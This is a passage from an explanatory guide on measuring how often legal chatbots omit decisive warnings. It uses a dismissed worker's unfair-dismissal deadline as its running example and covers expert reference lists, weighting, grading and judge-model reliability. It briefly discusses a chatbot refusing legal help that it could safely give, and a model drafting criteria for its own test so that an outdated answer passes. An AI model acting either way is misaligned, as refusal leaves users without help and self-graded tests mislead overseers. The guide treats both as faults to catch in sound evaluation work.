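She doesn't mention a deadline, a tribunal or Acas. A tester who knows the law can easily include one of those words by accident, and the test then shows only whether the chatbot can answer when prompted. Even adding "What should I do next?" makes the task easier, because it invites a list of steps.

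A tester can use a real question instead of inventing one. Cheong, Xia and colleagues did this for *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), when they asked 20 legal experts in six workshops how a chatbot should respond to requests for legal advice. According to *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, the University of Washington's account of the workshops, the researchers took posts from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, removed identifying details and edited the posts to cover a range of situations.

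Real posts contain gaps and irrelevant details that posts invented by lawyers tend to lack. However, a chatbot may have been trained on a public post and its replies. Similarly, some chatbots recognised the court cases that Escher and colleagues used.

### Fixing the place, date and facts

Each fact in the worker's message settles a point of law:

| Fact in the message | What could change without it |
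|---|---|
| A job in Leeds | In Belfast, she would deal with a different conciliation body and tribunal |
| Permanent | Agency and self-employed workers generally cannot claim unfair dismissal |
| Three years | With fourteen months' service, she could not bring an ordinary claim |
| On the spot | If she had worked a notice period, her time would run from its last day |
| Ten weeks ago | The time limit could be three months or six |

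The lower service requirement that starts in January 2027 would not change the third row, because according to the government's guide *Unfair dismissal rights*, the requirement that applies depends on the date the job ended.

"Ten weeks ago" causes the most trouble because the dismissal date depends on when the worker asks. If she asks on Monday 7 December 2026, her employer dismissed her on 28 September, so the old limit applies and the last day to notify Acas is 27 December. If she sends the same message on Thursday 10 December, ten weeks ago is 1 October, so the new limit applies and she has until 31 March 2027. A tester who wrote the list on Monday and ran the test on Thursday would mark correct answers wrong.

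The tester can avoid this by putting the date of dismissal in the message, although people often don't write that way. Alternatively, the tester can keep "ten weeks ago" and make sure the chatbot has today's date. A consumer app usually supplies the date automatically, but a model reached through a developer interface may not have it. The example assumes that the worker asks on 7 December and that the chatbot has that date.

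Every extra fact also makes the message less like what people really send. A tester can leave a fact out on purpose, but the list then needs an entry for the missing fact. If the worker hadn't said that she had been employed for three years, a good answer would have to tell her about the two-year requirement or ask how long she had worked there.

### Getting the lawyers to work separately

At least two lawyers should each write a list, because you can't tell from a single list what its author forgot. Both should practise employment law in England, ideally doing different work. One might act for employees and the other for employers, and a law centre adviser could be a third. A lawyer from Northern Ireland should check any entry about the law there.

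The lawyers should see the message and its date, but no chatbot's answer. A lawyer who has just read an answer tends to list its faults, and may miss a warning that the answer didn't bring to mind. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write and apply marking criteria, two annotators working independently on each question also wrote their criteria without seeing the answers.

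Asking the lawyers "What would you make sure she knew before she hung up?" is closer to what the tester wants than asking them to "list all relevant legal issues," which will produce an exam answer. For each warning, the lawyers should also write down what the worker could lose by not hearing it.

Group discussion is useful, but it should come after the experts have made their own lists. In Cheong and colleagues' workshops, experts took turns naming the factors they would consider in a particular case. Their points were very specific. For a question about the legal strategy for a mobile game, they wanted to know where the game operated, whether children played it and what data the advertisers collected. But people who hear each other's points can't produce independent lists. The first speaker may lead everyone towards the same few warnings, and nobody can tell afterwards which warnings each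 person would have missed alone.

### Merging the lists

Whoever merges the lists has to decide when two lawyers have given the same warning. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), a study of model-written criteria for legal and business reviews, treated two criteria as the same if they raised the same issue about the same thing and called for the same response. Under that rule, "act quickly" doesn't match either "you have three months less a day" or "contact Acas by 27 December". Those two overlap on the deadline, but only the second mentions Acas.

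Compound warnings need splitting because an answer could give one part without the other. "Contact Acas by 27 December", for example, contains a date and a step. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of marking criteria, describes the smallest useful unit as a single statement that a marker can judge yes or no. But splitting can go too far. Dividing the time limit into its length, its starting event and its last day would count the deadline three times.

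Each entry should also make sense on its own. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for drafting criteria with a model, gives its judge model one criterion and the answer, without the question. Such a judge could check "gives the deadline as 27 December 2026" but not "gives the correct deadline".

The merged list should keep every warning, including any that only one lawyer gave, until someone has checked it. In *RubricBench*, a senior reviewer combined the two annotators' versions and kept only the criteria on which there was consensus. That suits a short list of essentials for general questions, but in a legal list it could remove a warning that only a specialist would know to give.

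A tester who merges the lists should also record every source of each warning. Karkehabadi and colleagues kept only the first source of each criterion when they removed duplicates, so they could no longer tell whether different search methods had found the same one. A tester needs to know about this overlap to estimate what the list is still missing.

### Estimating what the lawyers missed

If the first lawyer lists nine warnings, the second lists eight, and six appear on both lists, together they have found 9 + 8 − 6 = 11 different warnings.

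The overlap gives a rough idea of how many warnings neither of them found. The second lawyer listed six of the first lawyer's nine, or two-thirds. If he catches two-thirds of all the warnings there are, his eight must be two-thirds of twelve. The formula is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the overlap:

9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12

By this estimate, one warning is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next.

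With lists this short, one merging decision can change the estimate. If the person merging the lists had treated one of the six shared warnings as two different ones, the overlap would be five, the lawyers would have found 12 warnings, and the estimate would be 14.4.

#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a warning on the first lawyer's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second's. But some warnings are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are really 20. Ten are obvious, and each has an 80% chance of being on any lawyer's list. The other ten are obscure, and each has a 10% chance. On average, each lawyer would list nine warnings, eight obvious and one obscure, and the two lists would share 6.5. The formula would then give 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12.5.

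That result is almost the same as in the example, but eight or nine warnings are still missing instead of one. Nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious warnings, so it shows only how thoroughly the lawyers have covered those.

Lawyers with the same background tend to miss the same warnings. Two employment specialists who have cited the three-month limit for twenty years might both forget that it changed in October, and neither might ask whether the worker's right to stay in the country depends on her job. The count of twelve warnings is therefore better read as a minimum.

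The estimate can also be too high. If each lawyer adds three far-fetched warnings that the other doesn't, the lists grow to 12 and 11 but still share six, and the formula gives 22. Recalculating after removing wrong or irrelevant warnings is therefore worthwhile. An estimate well above the number of warnings found is a good reason to bring in a third lawyer. If the estimate is close to that number, it is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

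#### Looking for the blind spots directly

Tribunal decisions are a good source of warnings for the list, because they record what people misunderstood. In a Northern Ireland decision published by BAILII, a free database of judgments, a man dismissed in June 2015 had found the three-month limit through an internet search at about that time. He assumed it started only when he heard the outcome of his internal appeal. A lawyer might not think to warn against that assumption, because lawyers know that an internal appeal does not delay the start of the limit.

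Tkachenko and colleagues use another method, in which a model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion on the draft list, and a separate reviewer who hasn't seen the list says what a good answer would still need. They also generate deliberately bad answers and look for flaws that the list doesn't cover. In their tests, models played all these parts, and the two steps together raised the average rank correlation with experts' lists from 0.362 to 0.395, where 1 would mean that both lists rank answers identically. The gain is small, but a tester can do the same with a lawyer as the reviewer. If an answer contains all four of the worker's warnings and a lawyer who reads it immediately asks about something else, the list probably needs another entry.

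### Checking each item against an official source

Lawyers can agree on an outdated rule, so somebody has to check each warning on the list against the law in force on the date of the question. The statute has the most authority but can be hard to read. Official guidance is easier to read but sometimes simplifies the law.

*Make a claim to an employment tribunal* simplifies the time limit for problems before 1 October to three months. Acas gives it as three months minus one day. A worker who counts three months from 28 September will arrive at 28 December, a day too late. The list should therefore specify in advance that "three months" alone doesn't meet the criterion, but the exact date or "three months minus one day" does.

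When an employer gives no notice, Acas counts the time limit from the date of dismissal, which for this worker is 28 September. Section 97 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a job as lasting until the end of the notice the employer should have given, but it does so for purposes such as length of service, not for the time limit. After three years' service that notice is three weeks, which would move her date to 19 October. A checker who used that later date by mistake would apply the six-month limit and tell her she had until 18 April 2027.

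Commercial articles are useful for checking the arithmetic. In Mondaq's *Longer Time Limits For Bringing Tribunal Claims From October*, an employee dismissed on the spot on 15 October 2026 has until 14 April 2027 to bring a claim, and would have had until 14 January under the old limit. Counting the same way from 28 September under the old limit gives 27 December. According to the article, the regulations also specify a "relevant date" for each kind of claim, so a tester who adapts the worker's list for another dispute can't assume that the date of dismissal still decides which limit applies.

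The Northern Ireland entry was the hardest to confirm from a current page. *What to do if you are unfairly dismissed*, on the Northern Ireland government's website, nidirect, gives a three-month limit and states that a worker normally needs one year's service, but the available copy dates from November 2024. A tribunal decision reported in Legal-Island's *Friday Round Up 27/03/2026* (2026) supports the three-month figure as of last spring. The Labour Relations Agency, not Acas, issues the certificate that a claimant needs after conciliation, according to nidirect's *Employment-related tribunals*. These sources are enough for an entry that only has to tell the worker that Northern Ireland has its own rules, but a question from a worker in Belfast would need a fresh check.

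For each entry, the tester should save a copy of the page and note its date. Acas rewrote its guidance this autumn, and someone who later disputes a mark will need to see the version the tester checked.

### Settling what is required and what is merely useful

Three lawyers will rarely agree on which warnings an answer must include. Testers of question-answering systems met the same problem in the early 2000s, in the TREC evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. For a question such as "Who is Aaron Copland?", an assessor listed the facts that an answer might contain. The assessor marked a fact "vital" if a good answer had to include it and "okay" if it was relevant but not necessary. A system lost marks for missing a vital fact but not for missing an okay one. Including an okay fact earned no marks, but it slightly increased the answer's length allowance, so the system lost no marks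 for the extra words.

The same division works for warnings. For the dismissed worker, the time limit and the Acas step are "vital". The Northern Ireland difference is only "okay" because she said she worked in Leeds, so leaving it out does not count as an omission. It is still of some use for checking whether an answer presents the English rules as "UK law", and it would be vital if she had said only that she lived in the UK.

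The warning about an internal appeal is harder to classify, but it belongs among the vital ones. The worker hasn't mentioned an appeal, and a lawyer could reasonably call the warning optional. But many employers offer one, and a chatbot may well suggest it. The man in the BAILII decision had the right time limit but misapplied it because of an internal appeal, so giving the worker the date would not have been enough to protect her from the same mistake. In the case that Legal-Island reported, the claimant argued that he had been waiting for an internal resolution, and the tribunal still refused to extend the time.

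#### Facts too remote to ask about

Some warnings can decide a case but still don't belong on the required list. A participant in the workshops on legal advice described a driver charged with drunk driving who had immigration status under DACA, a US programme that gives some people who arrived as children protection from deportation. A conviction might lead to deportation, which could completely change how the driver should approach a plea bargain. But according to the University of Washington account, it would be unrealistic to expect a chatbot to ask about DACA every time someone mentions a drunk-driving charge.

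The lawyers therefore have to consider both how much the user could lose and how likely the fact is, given what the user wrote. The dismissed worker's employer complained that she was slow. A health condition could easily be the reason, and she might then have a discrimination claim, so asking about her health is more reasonable than asking whether she had reported the company's accounts to a regulator. The seven-day limit for interim relief has also passed, so even a whistleblower would gain nothing from hearing about it in week ten.

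The participants thought a chatbot should deal with remote possibilities by admitting that its answer might be incomplete. That is honest but close to a disclaimer. A short conditional warning, such as "if a health problem slowed you down, you may also have a discrimination claim", can often be more useful.

Some participants also objected to chatbots giving personal advice at all, and most preferred statements of the form "if this, then that". A lawyer with that view might leave the exact date off the list, believing that a chatbot should not calculate it. The tester should explain beforehand that the list covers what a competent lawyer would tell the worker, not what a chatbot should be allowed to say. A conditional answer can still meet the criterion if it gives the correct period for dismissals before 1 October.

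#### When the lawyers still disagree

Discussion will settle some disagreements, especially if each lawyer has written down what the worker could lose. A tester could use votes for the rest. In 2006, Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman proposed asking several assessors which facts were vital and weighting each fact by the number who called it vital. This avoids a sharp line between vital and other facts that depends on one person's opinion.

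Votes measure agreement, however, and how many lawyers know a rule has little to do with how much harm it can cause. If one lawyer in three knows that a claim has a seven-day limit, voting would give that warning a third of the weight it should have. A warning should go on the list even if only one lawyer thought of it, provided that an official source supports it and the user could lose a claim without it. Voting is better for matters of judgement, such as whether to mention that the worker can ask her employer for written reasons for the dismissal.

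### Lawyers who list everything to protect themselves

One objection to this method is that lawyers tend to warn people about too much. A lawyer who leaves out a warning can be sued, as Jerre Miller was over the Togstads' claim, but one who adds an unnecessary warning risks very little. If lawyers do the same when they write the reference list, a chatbot could fail for leaving out points that no sensible adviser would raise in a first conversation. A long list also makes each decisive warning a smaller share of the total. A developer who tuned a chatbot to satisfy such a list would get answers with thirty warnings, and the worker might not notice the deadline among them.

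The tester can remove much of the lawyers' incentive to pad their lists by telling them that no client will rely on the lists and that nobody will publish their names beside particular entries. Requiring them to state the loss each warning guards against also discourages padding, because "she might complain later that I didn't mention it" is a loss to the lawyer, not the worker.

It also helps to limit the number of required warnings. Zhang and colleagues allowed two to ten criteria per question, and most questions had four to six. The limit should apply only to the final list, because limiting the lawyers' first drafts would cut the unusual warnings that the tester most wants to find.

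There is some evidence that careful human authors add few unnecessary criteria. When Zhang and colleagues rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, 10.1% of those written by people got the lowest rating, compared with 17.9% of those written by models. None of the questions was about law, though, and the annotators faced no professional liability.

Contrary to the objection, a lawyer's motive for including a warning also doesn't show whether people need it. A lawyer might add the entry on internal appeals purely out of caution, but people have still needed that warning.

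### Assigning the weights

The example uses a scale up to 10, like PRBench's, and the four weights add up to 25.

| What the answer must tell the worker | Weight | Status | Checked against | Recheck on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has until 27 December 2026, or three months minus one day from her dismissal | 10 | Vital | Acas | 10 December 2026 |
| She must notify Acas before she can claim | 8 | Vital | Acas | 1 January 2027 |
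| An internal appeal does not stop the clock | 5 | Vital | Acas | 1 January 2027 |
| Northern Ireland has different rules | 2 | Okay | nidirect | 10 December 2026 |

The time limit gets the highest weight because a worker who misses it will probably lose her claim. She could also lose it by skipping the Acas step, but she has a better chance of discovering that requirement in time, since the tribunal's claim form has a field for the number on her conciliation certificate. The appeal warning matters only if she appeals.

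These weights apply only to this message. If the worker had added "I've appealed and they'll tell me in January", the appeal warning would deserve as much weight as the time limit warning, because waiting for the result would take her past 27 December.

The difference between 10 and 8 is a matter of opinion. A scale with three labels would work nearly as well, and lawyers will find it easier to agree on three labels than on ten numbers. Tkachenko and colleagues label criteria critical, major or minor and give them 5, 3 and 1 points. If the first two warnings are critical, the appeal is major and Northern Ireland is minor, the total is 14. The time limit would then make up 36% of the total instead of 40%, and the appeal 21% instead of 20%.

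Equal weights are simpler still, but they would make the Northern Ireland entry worth as much as the deadline. Giving the deadline more weight isn't enough to protect the user, because an answer that omits only the deadline would still earn 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. The list should therefore mark which warnings are decisive, so that the tester can report them separately.

The lawyers need to settle the weights before anyone runs the test. Someone who already knows that a favoured chatbot never mentions Acas may find reasons to think a weight of 8 for that warning is too high.

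### Recording when the list expires

A reference list can go out of date when the law changes. If an official source has announced the change in advance, as Acas had with the October time limits, the tester can put an expiry date on the list from the start.

The worker's list goes out of date for a different reason. From 10 December, "ten weeks ago" means October, so the first entry has to change to six months minus one day, and the fourth has to change with it. For a dismissal on 28 September, the limit is about three months in both England and Northern Ireland, and the main differences are which bodies the worker deals with and how long she must have worked. But for a dismissal on 1 October, a worker in Belfast has about half as long as one in Leeds, and someone could lose a claim by relying on an answer that ignored the difference. Two points would then look too low for any user who hadn't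 said where she worked.

A tester who puts "28 September" in the message avoids that problem but creates another, because the worker's deadline passes on 27 December. If the worker asks in January, the answer should tell her that she is out of time, that a tribunal may refuse a late claim, and that she should get advice at once. Telling her only that the time limit is three months minus one day would be accurate but of little help.

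Someone should also review the list whenever a source page changes, even if no expiry date has passed. If a test runs for several weeks, the tester needs to keep each version of the list and record which one applied to each answer.

### Lists drafted by a model

Having several lawyers write the list is expensive, and a language model can produce a plausible one in seconds. But Karkehabadi and colleagues found that their system was much better at suggesting entries than at choosing which to keep.

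They tested it on reviews of the documents behind business deals. In one task, the model had to prepare a memo on a proposed supplier from eight documents, including a draft contract, a procurement policy and internal emails. Senior practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. Without seeing these criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted its own in several ways, such as working through the contract terms or following one company's name from document to document.

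The drafts produced an average of 390 criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the practitioners' criteria. Because 390 is too many to mark answers against, the system picked its best 60, and coverage fell to 34.9%, or about 22 of the practitioners' average of 62. The selection caused this drop, since choosing from the same pool using the practitioners' list kept the full 87.6% with 60 criteria or fewer.

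The system chose badly because it favoured points that appeared repeatedly in the pool in different words. In a list of legal warnings, "act quickly" might appear a dozen times and a seven-day limit only once. Having the model prune the pool worked no better. Both methods the researchers tried removed useful criteria and lowered the list's overall quality.

The study also found that each new way of searching the documents added between 6 and 10 percentage points of coverage, while drafting more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5. A tester will probably learn little by asking a model for more warnings. Asking separately about deadlines, steps that must come first, common claimant mistakes, and rules that differ in other jurisdictions should help more.

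These figures are provisional. They come from four tasks, and the model that drafted the criteria also decided whether they matched the practitioners' criteria, with no human check. The model could also search a set of documents, whereas the dismissed worker supplies four sentences.

#### Expert and model-written criteria compared

Zhang and colleagues found much lower coverage. They tested five methods of drafting criteria with a model, and the drafts included only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people had written for the same questions. The best method started from broad headings written by people. The two studies are hard to compare because Zhang's lists averaged between 4 and 15 criteria instead of hundreds, and the questions covered general chat, coding, science and safety.

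The study also measured how much the missing criteria mattered. Seven models had to pick which of two answers people had preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. Six were right 55% to 60% of the time with criteria they wrote themselves, and 83% to 85% with human-written ones. The seventh, the older GPT-4o-mini, improved from 47% to 73%. Having the models write more criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash did better with two human-written criteria chosen at random (75%) than with many sets of its own (about 57%).

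One published example resembles a legal question that doesn't give a location. A user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria rewarded a correct calculation, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. A list of legal warnings drafted in the same way could reward a chatbot for guessing that a tenant lives in California instead of asking.

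Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human lists, and Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations. That label would be too harsh for a list of warnings. A suggestion that no lawyer made could be irrelevant or a warning they all forgot, so somebody has to check it.

In the newest results, the method from Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to the law and finance tasks in PRBench. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.516 with those based on the experts' criteria. The model that drafted the criteria had help from the experts' step-by-step reasoning for each task. The correlation also can't show whether a particular warning was on the list, because two lists can produce similar rankings even if only one contains the filing deadline. The researchers recommend that experts always review the criteria their method produces.

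#### Where a model fits in the procedure

The safest time to use a model is after the lawyers have handed in their own lists. If they see its suggestions first, they may only edit them, and any warning the model missed is more likely to stay missing. A lawyer can then review the model's suggestions, and those the lawyer keeps get the same source check as the other warnings.

A lawyer should screen a model's list before it goes into the two-sample formula. If a lawyer gives nine warnings and a model gives 40, with seven shared, the formula estimates a total of 51. If a lawyer then strikes out 30 of the model's warnings as irrelevant or wrong, leaving ten that include the seven shared ones, the estimate falls to about 13.

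Letting a model draft the list for its own test is also unwise. If it learned English employment law before the limits changed, it could write a criterion requiring the old three-month limit for a dismissal in October, give that limit in its answer, and pass. Using another company's model to draft the list reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because both models may have learned the old limit from the same web pages.

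## Grading answers against the list and calculating omission rates

Once the reference list is finished, a tester can grade the chatbot's answer on each warning in turn. A yes-or-no grade is too coarse, because a user who reads the wrong deadline is in a different position from one who reads nothing about time limits.

### Five grades for each warning

The examples below are for the first entry on the dismissed worker's list, her deadline of 27 December 2026.

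| Grade | What the answer might contain | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and specific | "Contact Acas by 27 December 2026" | Full |
| Correct but conditional on a missing fact | "If your job ended before 1 October, three months minus a day; if later, six" | Full |
| Generic | "Time limits may apply" | None |
| Wrong | "You have six months" | None, and counted separately |
| Absent | Nothing about time | None |

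A conditional warning earns full credit if it names the fact that matters and gives the correct rule for the worker's case, because she knows when she lost her job and can tell which rule applies. "It depends on your circumstances" does neither, so it is generic. Sometimes there are too many rules to list, as when an American tenant facing eviction doesn't name a state. The chatbot can then earn the credit by asking for the state and explaining that the time to respond depends on it.

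A generic warning gets no credit because it would be the same in week one as in week twelve. The omission rate counts generic and absent warnings together, since neither gives the user the warning she needed. Wrong warnings are counted separately.

Graders do not grade disclaimers separately. If the only relevant sentence in an answer is "I am not a lawyer, please consult one", they mark the deadline as absent. They give credit for "See an employment lawyer before 27 December" because it includes the date.

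Before marking starts, the tester should settle how to treat answers that fall between two grades. "Three months", without the "minus one day", should be graded wrong because it is a day too long. An answer that gives the right limit in one paragraph and the wrong one in its summary is also wrong. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, likewise says that when an exam script contradicts itself, the marker must not pick whichever version scores best.

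*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026) shows that markers can disagree when the marking rules don't cover an omission. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. For ten answers, the official rules settled how to mark both the conclusion and the legal basis, and all 29 markers gave similar scores. The other five answers reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive statutory citation, and the rules didn't cover that. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Each examiner had a coherent reason, so more careful reading would not have resolved the disagreement. Twenty-two of the models gave scores in or near the 6-to-8 range.

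Half marks for generic warnings would be a mistake for a similar reason. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), which tests automatic marking of whether answers contain expected facts, uses the labels "support", "partial support" and "no support". Its judge model assigned "partial support" more often than the human assessors did. If generic warnings earn nothing, the marker only has to distinguish them from specific ones, because a vague sentence gets the same score whether it is marked generic or absent.

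### Checking a stated deadline against the law

Grading a deadline warning requires checking that the cited rule applies to the user's case, as well as that it exists. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to define legal hallucination, gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A chatbot that answered "yes" could still cite a real rule on the right subject, since Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. A user who read that answer on day 40 might abandon an appeal that was still open.

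Their framework has two parts. The first takes every claim in the answer that could change what the user does and links it to the legal authority behind it. The claim passes only if the authority:

- exists;
- supports what the answer claims;
- applies to the user's place and circumstances;
- is in force on the relevant date;
- has the legal status that the answer gives it (a dissenting opinion, for instance, is not binding law).

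The 30-day claim fails because the rule does not apply to this user, though the claim would pass if the user had lost to a private company.

The second part grades the type of response. The chatbot could answer, narrow its answer to what the law supports, ask for a missing fact, warn of a likely mistake, decline to answer, or correct a false assumption in the question. A good reply may do several of these.

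Another of their questions comes from a tenant whose landlord refuses to fix the heating, and who wants to know how long there is to file a claim. The tenant gives no location. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three replies to it:

- One gives a general deadline of 30 days and fails both parts, because no such universal deadline exists.
- One refuses to give legal advice about housing. It contains no false claim, so it passes the first part, but it fails the second because it withholds guidance that the chatbot could safely give.
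- One explains that the deadline depends on the place, the lease, the date of the tenant's notice and the forum. It offers to go through the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice. It passes both.

In the five-grade scheme, the third reply would be correct but conditional on a missing fact.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose a veto. When the stakes are high, a reply that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero for the second part, however many sensible questions it includes. Without the veto, the reply's other strengths could offset a date that causes someone to lose their home. A tester using the five grades can apply a similar rule by failing any answer with a wrong decisive warning.

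#### How far the framework catches silence

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels in a pilot with six questions. They wrote three replies to each by hand, which made 18 replies and 42 pairs of a claim and its authority. The pilot shows that the labels can separate replies that a simple citation check would treat alike. It does not show how often real chatbots make these mistakes, because no chatbot wrote the replies. It also does not show whether independent lawyers would choose the same labels. The researchers suggest testing both next, with 20 to 50 questions and real systems.

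The first part has a serious gap for omissions because it starts from the claims in the answer. The answer to the Georgia worker, for example, would have an error rate of zero. The paper's rules also usually exempt generic warnings, such as a statement that deadlines can vary, from checking.

The second part can catch some missing warnings, because a reply without a warning loses marks if the experts decide that a good reply must include one. But the label records only that the chatbot warned about something. A reply that told the Georgia worker not to delete her messages might get credit without mentioning the deadline.

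The paper also defines claim recall as the share of a "gold set" of claims that appears among the claims extracted from an answer. If the gold set is a reference list of what a good answer should include, claim recall measures omissions. But the paper also uses "recall" for how well a tool finds the claims that an answer does contain, and that kind of recall would not detect anything the answer leaves out.

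The veto could even encourage leaving deadlines out, because a reply with an unsupported date scores zero, while one that never mentions time may lose only part of its marks. The framework is therefore best for checking whether a stated warning is correct, and the tester still needs the lawyers' list to find the missing ones.

### Scoring the dismissed worker's answer

Suppose the chatbot gives the worker in Leeds this answer: "Dismissal without warning after three years may well be unfair. You must notify Acas before you can claim, and time limits may apply. Northern Ireland has different rules." With the weights the lawyers set beforehand, the marking is as follows:

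| Warning | Decisive? | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has until 27 December | Yes | Generic | 0 of 10 |
| She must notify Acas first | Yes | Correct and specific | 8 of 8 |
| An internal appeal does not stop the clock | No | Absent | 0 of 5 |
| Northern Ireland has different rules | No | Correct and specific | 2 of 2 |

The appeal warning isn't decisive here because the worker hasn't mentioned an appeal.

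The answer includes two of the four warnings, so its omission rate is 50% if each warning counts equally. It scores 10 of the 25 points, so its omission rate by weight is 60%. It omits one of the two decisive warnings.

Any one of these figures could mislead on its own, as a comparison with three other possible answers shows:

| What the answer gives | Warnings given | Points | Decisive warnings missing |
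|---|---|---|---|
| Acas and Northern Ireland | 2 of 4 | 10 of 25 | 1 of 2 |
| Deadline and Acas | 2 of 4 | 18 of 25 | 0 of 2 |
| Deadline only | 1 of 4 | 10 of 25 | 1 of 2 |
| Everything except the deadline | 3 of 4 | 15 of 25 | 1 of 2 |

The last answer has the most warnings of the four, but the worker could still lose her claim if she relied on it. Only the second answer gives her both things she needs, yet it has the same number of warnings as the first. The second answer scores differently from the first on points, but the first and third have the same score even though only the third tells her the date. The decisive count separates the second answer from the other three but is the same for those three. A report with all three figures lets the reader see these differences, and it should also name the decisive warnings that were missing.

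The result also depends on what the tester counts. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a study that compares chatbot answers by the facts they contain, describes two choices: whether to count every fact or only the vital ones, and whether to accept partial support. Applied to the worker's answer, with each warning counting equally and a generic warning as partial support, those choices give four different scores:

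| | Generic warnings don't count | Generic warnings count |
|---|---|---|
| Vital warnings only | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| All warnings | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The study chose the most lenient combination because the strictest was too harsh for its purpose, particularly when there were few facts to count. The left-hand column is the correct one for an omission test. Strictly speaking, the top row is also better, because the Northern Ireland warning is optional. The report should state which row the tester used.

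Testers must also choose whether to average omission rates across questions or pool the warnings. If one answer omits two of four warnings and another omits two of sixteen, the average of the two rates is 31%, but the pooled rate is four out of twenty, or 20%. Pooling gives more weight to questions with longer lists, so testers usually want the average, which weights each user's question equally.

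### Using a model to do the marking

A test with 60 questions, five warnings per question and three runs produces 900 grades for each chatbot. Escher and colleagues estimated that labelling their 26,910 responses by hand would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work. Most large tests therefore use a judge model, and the grades depend heavily on how the tester words the judge's task.

Asking a judge model whether anything is missing works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of medical consultation notes that were identical except that one note either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would get 50%.

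Neither rewording the instructions nor combining eight verdicts produced usable detection. Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then check the note for each one helped, but both versions of this method still missed most of the omissions. One flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

Legal testers have an advantage because lawyers have already written the list. But Fox and colleagues also found that graders did especially badly when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but restated elsewhere. A generic warning could cause similar errors, because it alludes to the deadline without stating it.

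The same weakness appears when models review answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers added wrong items to a key and removed correct ones. Models caught 71% to 86% of the additions but only 10% to 15% of the removals, so a judge model's approval is poor evidence that a reference list is complete.

The judge should see one warning at a time, choose one of the five grades and quote the passage that supports its choice. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the answer, although, as Nagl points out, this doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion. The program should also add up the points, because models make arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues divided the work similarly for LexRubric, where the judge checks each item independently and never calculates the score.

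#### What kappa measures

To check whether a judge model is reliable, researchers have people mark a sample of the same answers and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can overstate the judge's reliability. If a chatbot gives 90% of the expected warnings, a judge that marks every warning as given will agree with a careful lawyer 90% of the time without detecting any omissions.

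Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each marker uses each grade. The lawyer marks 90% of the warnings as given and the careless judge marks 100%, so they would agree 90% of the time by chance, which is also how often they do agree. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90), or zero, on a scale where perfect agreement gives 1. If a better judge also marked 90% as given, and agreed with the lawyer on 95% of items, chance agreement would be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa would be 0.72.

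Kappa also tends to fall when there are more grades. Nagl reports that agreement is higher on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer scales, partly because yes-or-no verdicts discard information. A tester can keep the five grades but calculate kappa twice, once for all five and once for credit against no credit. The omission rate depends mainly on the distinction between credit and no credit.

#### How well judges and people agree

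These are the main published figures for judges that mark legal answers item by item or label them yes or no:

| Study | What the markers decided | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | Whether answers met each criterion, on 101 tasks | 0.603 and 0.605 for the two best judges | 0.589 |
| LexRubric (Chen and colleagues) | Whether answers met each criterion, on 50 questions | 0.589 (79.36% agreement) | Not reported |
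| Escher and colleagues | Whether each of 102 responses gave legal advice | 0.62 and 0.59, against two people | 0.78 |

The judges' figures are all close to 0.6, but the human figures range from 0.59 to 0.78. Akyürek and colleagues therefore reported that their judge did as well as an expert, while the judge that Escher and colleagues used fell clearly short of their human annotators. The difference seems to come mostly from the human annotators. The two in the Escher study had designed the questions together and had already discussed their disagreements over the marking rules on earlier transcripts, so they were more likely to agree. Their figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.90, because it is based on only 102 responses.

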